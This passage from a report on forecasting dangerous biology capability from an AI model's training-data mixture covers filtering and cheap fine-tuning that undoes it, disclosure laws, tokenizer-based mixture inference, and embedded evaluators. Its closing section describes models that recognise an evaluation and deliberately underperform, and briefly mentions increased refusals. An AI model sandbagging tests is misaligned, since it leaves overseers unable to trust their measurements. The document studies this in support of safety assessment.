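O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. Most of those documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the filter may catch a smaller share of relevant forum posts, translations or lecture notes. Nobody has labelled the whole web, so it is not known how much relevant text the original data contained or what fraction of it remains.

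Even a constant error rate leaves more text in a longer run. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the unfiltered tokens are relevant and the filter misses 2 percent of those:

| Length of the run | Relevant tokens before filtering | Relevant tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 550 billion tokens | 550 million | 11 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion | 300 million |

The second remainder is about twice the size of the set that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models, and they went through that set twice. The remainder would probably have less effect, because it is scattered through the whole training run and less carefully chosen. But larger models need fewer examples, and the proportion at which a model starts to memorise a fact falls as the model grows.

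Rathi and Radford warn that filtering may become less effective again in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous subject from a few passages that the filter missed. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They saw no sign of this decline in their own models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect of filtering kept growing up to 3 billion.

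### Restoring the data is not removal in reverse

A filtering experiment gives the loss at two shares, the original one and one near zero. Many curves pass through both points. Suppose that removing a domain with a 3 percent share raises the loss on it from 2.20 to 2.50. Four possible curves give very different forecasts for other shares:

| Shape of the curve | Loss at 1.5% | Loss at 6% | Gain from raising 3% to 6% |
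|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| Exponential, levelling off at 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| Steep near zero | 2.27 | 2.12 | 0.08 |
| Single threshold at 2% | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0 |

The removal experiment does set a limit if returns diminish, meaning that each additional percentage point lowers the loss by no more than the one before. In that case,

$$L(h) - L(2h) \le L(0) - L(h)$$

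so doubling the share can't lower the loss by more than removing the domain raised it. The limit holds only if the same kind of text takes the domain's place in the first case and gives way to it in the second. A threshold between h and 2h would break it. It also applies to loss and not to test scores, which can rise faster as the loss falls.

The available evidence suggests the first data restored have the largest effect. Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced errors into their token labels, which let some medical text back in. Even a low error rate made filtering much less effective, and further errors weakened it less. Hernandez and colleagues' result with a trace of Python also supports this. However, the label-error test doesn't isolate the effect of restoring medical text, because the same errors also removed harmless text.

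When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40 percent of the run, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. The model had kept much of what it had already learned from medical text. A developer who removes a dangerous subject only from the late phase of training should therefore expect much less protection.

Fine-tuning on a small, concentrated dataset can restore much of what a model lost through filtering. Maiwald and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost performance by training on the removed proteins. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the original training compute by the 6ND approximation. They estimate that this cost 47 to 79 dollars, and that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already has suitable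 data. That attack used 305 million tokens, equal to 0.06 percent of the model's original training.

The data may be harder to obtain than the compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection might require scarcer expertise. This difficulty hinders outsiders more than the developer, who already has the text that the filter removed.

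The two studies that measured recovery at several model sizes reported opposite trends. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a fraction of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the difference may arise because Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more tokens, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion. When pretraining grows with model size, the fraction can fall even if the amount of fine-tuning rises.

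### No public mixing law for a dangerous domain

No public study appears to have fitted a data mixing law to a dangerous domain. The experiments on weapons-related text compare models trained with and without a filter, but don't vary the subject's share in known steps. Rathi and Radford come closest, using medicine as a safer subject. They fitted loss against compute for each type of filter, and in another test they varied the filter's strictness so that it removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. But a stricter filter also removes more neighbouring text along with the medical text, so the results don't isolate the effect of medicine's share.

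O'Brien and colleagues have released one model that could provide an intermediate data point. The filter applied to its training data removed only 0.9 percent of the main-phase documents and 2.0 percent of the late-phase ones. The team left this model out of its main tests, but an outside researcher could run the same biology questions on it.

A proper fit would need models trained with known fractions of the removed text restored, such as a tenth, a quarter and a half, and at least one model trained with a larger share of it than the original data had. This would be expensive with models large enough to give informative biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs cost up to 476,000 dollars in total, and their unfiltered model still answered fewer than half of the harder multiple-choice questions correctly. Smaller models would be cheaper, but the researchers would have to measure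 loss on biology text and then find a way to convert it into a score.

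## What an assessor can see and calculate

Every forecast described so far starts from a known data mixture. Leading developers don't publish theirs, so an assessor has to work from legally required disclosures, what they can infer from the model, or what the developer agrees to share.

### What developers must disclose

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training but does not require the exact mix of sources. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the types of content in general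 terms, names the largest public datasets, and lists the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by amount of content.

A provider could triple the share of biology in its pretraining data without changing its published summary. Providers must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of the same type, so a growing collection of papers might have to be named. But the template seems to count the size of a dataset, not how often the model is trained on it, so a provider that tripled biology's share by training on the same text three times as often could publish the same summary. For text licensed from a publisher, the provider only has to state that it has such licences and what type of data they cover.

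Regulators can obtain more. Annex XI of the Act lists documentation that providers must give the AI Office on request, including where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered them, the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. The annex does not mention sampling proportions or the order of training, but the Commission can request additional information and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so an appointed expert might see a mixture that other outsiders cannot.

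California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets before they release or substantially modify a generative AI system (State of California, *Civil Code section 3111*). Mondaq's *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* counts 12 required items, including the sources, the types of data and the number of data points, which developers may give as a range. Developers must also disclose when they first used the datasets, which is rarely made public. But Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. An earlier draft required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators recognised that too much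 detail might let competitors infer a model's data.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, have been just as general. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, describe the training data in a sentence or two as public web content, third-party data and material from users or contractors. Neither gives proportions, so both are much less informative than the four percentages Meta published for Llama 3.

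| Disclosure | Proportions | Topics | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | No | General types of content, main datasets and websites | Dates of collection |
| EU documentation for regulators | Not listed | Scope and main characteristics | Not listed |
| California AB 2013 | No | Types of data | Dates of collection and first use |
| System cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 | No | No | At most a cut-off date |

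### Inferring the mixture from a tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Many developers publish the ordered list of merges, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate the cost of their queries. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such lists to recover the proportions of different kinds of text in the data a tokenizer was trained on.

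Each merge shows that one pair was at least as common as every other pair at that step. If α_i is the share of category i and c_{i,p} is how often pair p occurs in a fixed amount of that category, then choosing pair m at some step implies

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

Here is an invented example with two categories and three pairs:

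| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" then "h" | 30 | 5 |
| Semicolon then line break | 2 | 20 |
| "i" then "n" | 24 | 8 |

The tokenizer's first two merges can narrow English's share of the text to a range of 0.4 percentage points. If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, English must make up at least 34.9 percent of the text, because otherwise the semicolon pair would have been more common. If it merged the semicolon pair next, ahead of "i" and "n", English can make up at most 35.3 percent.

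In practice, an outsider has only samples of similar text, so some of the inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore look for the proportions that violate them least, using up to 30,000 merges. They tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language. With five domains (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, because English text from different sources shares most of its vocabulary. Unsuitable sample text also makes the estimates much less accurate. When they used Wikipedia articles in place of web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

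An error of 1.3 points might be small enough to detect a rise in biology from 2 to 6 percent. But the method recovers the data behind the tokenizer, and developers may choose those data differently from the model's training data. Meta published the sources for its first LLaMA model, and they look very different from what the tokenizer suggests:

| Source | Reported training data | Inferred tokenizer data |
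|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82% | 11.3% |
| Books | 4.5% | 23.1% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 8% |

Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books because their vocabulary is more standard. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, and Meta extended it for Llama 3. If a developer changes the share of biology in the pretraining data but keeps the tokenizer, the merge list stays the same and the method can't detect the change.

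### What triggers a new assessment

Developers' early safety frameworks mostly tied new assessments to compute and time. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the thresholds at a fourfold increase and six months. Effective compute adjusts the number of training operations for improvements in method, so a better data mixture could count towards it. Anthropic's threshold also referred to risk-relevant domains, which could have included biology.

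Other triggers depend on capability or on the calendar. OpenAI's 2025 framework applied to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assesses companies instead of individual models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests triggers based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power at run time and the tools available to the model.

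None of these documents makes a change in the data mixture a trigger by itself. A capability trigger should eventually catch such a change, but someone has to suspect that a capability has increased before they test for it.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not exceed them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Unlike compute, loss falls when the data improve. But OpenAI published its models' losses on its own codebase, and tripling the biology papers in the training data would probably change those losses little and might even make them slightly worse. A trigger for biological risk would need to use the loss on biology text. The post also acknowledges that developers' losses are hard to compare because they use different training mixtures and evaluation sets.

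### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said its evaluators could observe training and examine how it builds its models. That seems to include the training data, although Anthropic, as reported, didn't mention the data mixture.

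Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement a month later. Six METR employees had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits. If architecture includes the number of parameters, METR would lack one of the inputs to a scaling law. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It was the evaluator best placed to interpret a change in biology data, but it had less access than METR. Its access was the lowest of three levels, which covers narrow investigations and requires approval to publish.

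OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. They can receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But these assessments are about alignment and safeguards. Apollo will use relevant training data to check whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four is assigned to forecast a dangerous capability from the pretraining mixture.

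OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and a data mixture could easily count as intellectual property. An assessor who wants the mixture should therefore write it into the agreed scope before work begins. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the projects valuable but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

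### A worked case: biology papers from 2 to 6 percent

Suppose an assessor has the old and new mixtures. The developer plans to train a new model of the same size as the old one, again on 15 trillion tokens, but with biology papers raised from 2 to 6 percent of the mixture throughout the run, replacing ordinary web text. The assessor also has a private virology test of 300 four-option questions. The old model answers 50 percent correctly, and its loss on the correct answers is 1.90 per token. These numbers are invented, but the sizes of the errors below are based on the experiments described earlier.

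The developer has 150 billion distinct tokens of biology papers. The old run used them twice, and the new one will use them six times. This is equivalent to 295 billion fresh tokens in the old run and 788 billion in the new one, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The effective share therefore rises from 2.0 to about 5.3 percent, although this correction for repetition is rough.

The assessor next trains a dozen small proxy models with between 1 and 10 percent biology and fits Ye and colleagues' exponential law to their losses on the answers. Suppose the biology coefficient is −3 relative to web text, with a plausible range of −2 to −4, and the part of the loss that no mixture can remove is 1.60 at the target model's size. The new loss is then

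$$L' = 1.60 + (1.90 - 1.60)\,e^{-3 \times 0.033} \approx 1.872$$

The loss falls by 0.028, or by between 0.019 and 0.037 given the uncertainty in the coefficient. Without the correction for repetition, the central estimate would have been 0.034.

Extrapolating from the proxies to the large model adds more error. Shukor and colleagues' worst error on a single domain was a little over 4 percent of the loss, and 4 percent here would be 0.076. Most of that error should be the same for both mixtures and cancel when their losses are compared, but nobody has measured how much does. If a fifth of it doesn't cancel, it adds 0.015 in either direction, and the forecast fall in loss widens to between 0.004 and 0.052.

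The assessor can express the change as extra training by using the data term of the standard scaling law, which is 0.084 for 15 trillion tokens. A fall in loss of 0.028 is equivalent to training on the old mixture for 4.3 times as long. The ends of the range give 1.2 and 31 times. The upper figure is high because a fall of 0.052 is more than half of the 0.084 that unlimited additional data could remove. The law's constants describe general text, so even this range may be too narrow for virology.

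The last step converts loss to a score. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their curves to loss in bits per byte, and at 4.5 bytes per token, the central estimate of the fall in loss is about 0.009 bits per byte. On the steepest part of their curves, that would add 0.8 points on MMLU and 2.1 on HellaSwag. Across the full range of losses, the gain is 0.1 to 3.8 points. But their forecasts were off by 8 to 11 points on school science tests. If half of a 10-point error is common to both models and cancels, an error of 5 points remains.

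| Result | Central estimate | Range | Error added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective share of biology | 5.3% | Up to 6% | The repetition formula may not fit one domain |
| Fall in loss, mixing law | 0.028 | 0.019 to 0.037 | Coefficient estimated from small models |
| Fall in loss, large model | 0.028 | 0.004 to 0.052 | Up to 0.015 from scaling |
| Equivalent length of training | 4.3 times | 1.2 to 31 times | Constants from general text |
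| Change in virology score | +1 to +2 points | −5 to +9 points | Up to 5 points from the loss-to-score curve |

The same change is large when measured as extra training but small when measured as a test score. It would probably have required a new assessment under Anthropic's former fourfold trigger, but it would not require one under a trigger based on a forecast gain of 5 points.

Whether to test again depends on how close the old model's score is to a dangerous one. Suppose the assessor considers 57 percent dangerous and treats the range of −5 to +9 as the middle 95 percent of a normal distribution. The chance that the new model gains at least the 7 points needed to reach that score is then about 8 percent. Testing again is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 percent of the expected harm from missing such a model, which it almost certainly does for a serious biological risk. If the old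 model had scored 40 percent, the new one would need to gain 17 points, which is extremely unlikely by the same calculation. An inexpensive automated test might then be enough, if nothing else about the model had changed.

The calculation also assumes smooth behaviour, so it leaves out a threshold at which many facts become learnable together. It would not apply if the developer saved the extra biology data for the last phase of training.

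### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and tools

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. They also train models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. An assessor can't see any of this in the data mixture, and OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the pretraining loss.

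OpenAI's published losses suggest how large the omission can be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress between them must have come from later training and reasoning. A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. Even so, an assessor who had forecast GPT-5.2's abilities from its pretraining loss would have expected abilities close to GPT-4's.

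If both models go through the same later training, some of its effect cancels in a comparison. But reinforcement learning can magnify a small difference in pretraining, because a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from. A model that makes 64 attempts at a problem, with a 0.1 percent chance of success on each, has a 6 percent chance of solving it at least once. If extra biology data raises the chance per attempt to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one success rises to 27 percent. Testing the two base models with one attempt per question would hardly show a difference, yet the model with more biology data would have far more successes to learn from.

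Synthetic data, which developers generate with another AI model, can cover subjects that its domain label doesn't show, because the other model draws on what it learned from its own training data. If a developer filters virology out of the web text but adds synthetic science lessons written by a model trained on unfiltered text, some virology may return under the label of general science. The EU template requires providers to name the general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate training data, but not to report the share of each subject in the output. An assessor would have to sample the synthetic text to estimate those shares.

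Tools such as web search can supply facts that a model lacks, as abstracts in the prompt did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. For a model with search, the share of biology in its pretraining data may matter less for looking up facts than for assessing which sources are reliable or detecting that a protocol has gone wrong. The mandatory parts of the EU summary do not cover documents that a model retrieves while running, unless it also learns from them.

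### Forecasting compared with testing

Testing the finished model measures the combined effect of all these causes, including ones the assessor didn't know about. It also requires far less information from the developer. Pachocki's account is a reason not to rely on loss. He writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, even though OpenAI had tracked the measure for years. An outsider with a few proxy models should not expect to make that prediction when the developer with the most direct access to those losses couldn't.

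But a finished model's test score is also uncertain. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, explains that it is hard to know whether results apply outside the specific settings of a test. Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 300 questions, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the test could not reliably detect the expected gain of 1 or 2 points in the worked case. The loss on the correct answers would measure that gain more sensitively, but calculating it requires the probabilities that the model gives to each token. An embedded evaluator with checkpoints can get these probabilities, but an outside user often can't.

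A forecast is most useful before training, when the developer can still change the mixture and the assessor has time to prepare. Experts may need months to write a good virology test. If the forecast depends on a small number of biology collections, the assessor can ask to see samples from those first and ask the developer to save checkpoints for testing during the run.

A forecast can also help the assessor interpret a surprising test result. OpenAI expects models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. If the new model's loss on virology text falls as forecast but its test score drops by 15 points, the assessor has a reason to try other question formats, fine-tune the model on similar tasks and look for signs that it did badly on purpose. The drop might have another cause, such as later training that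 makes the model refuse more questions about viruses.
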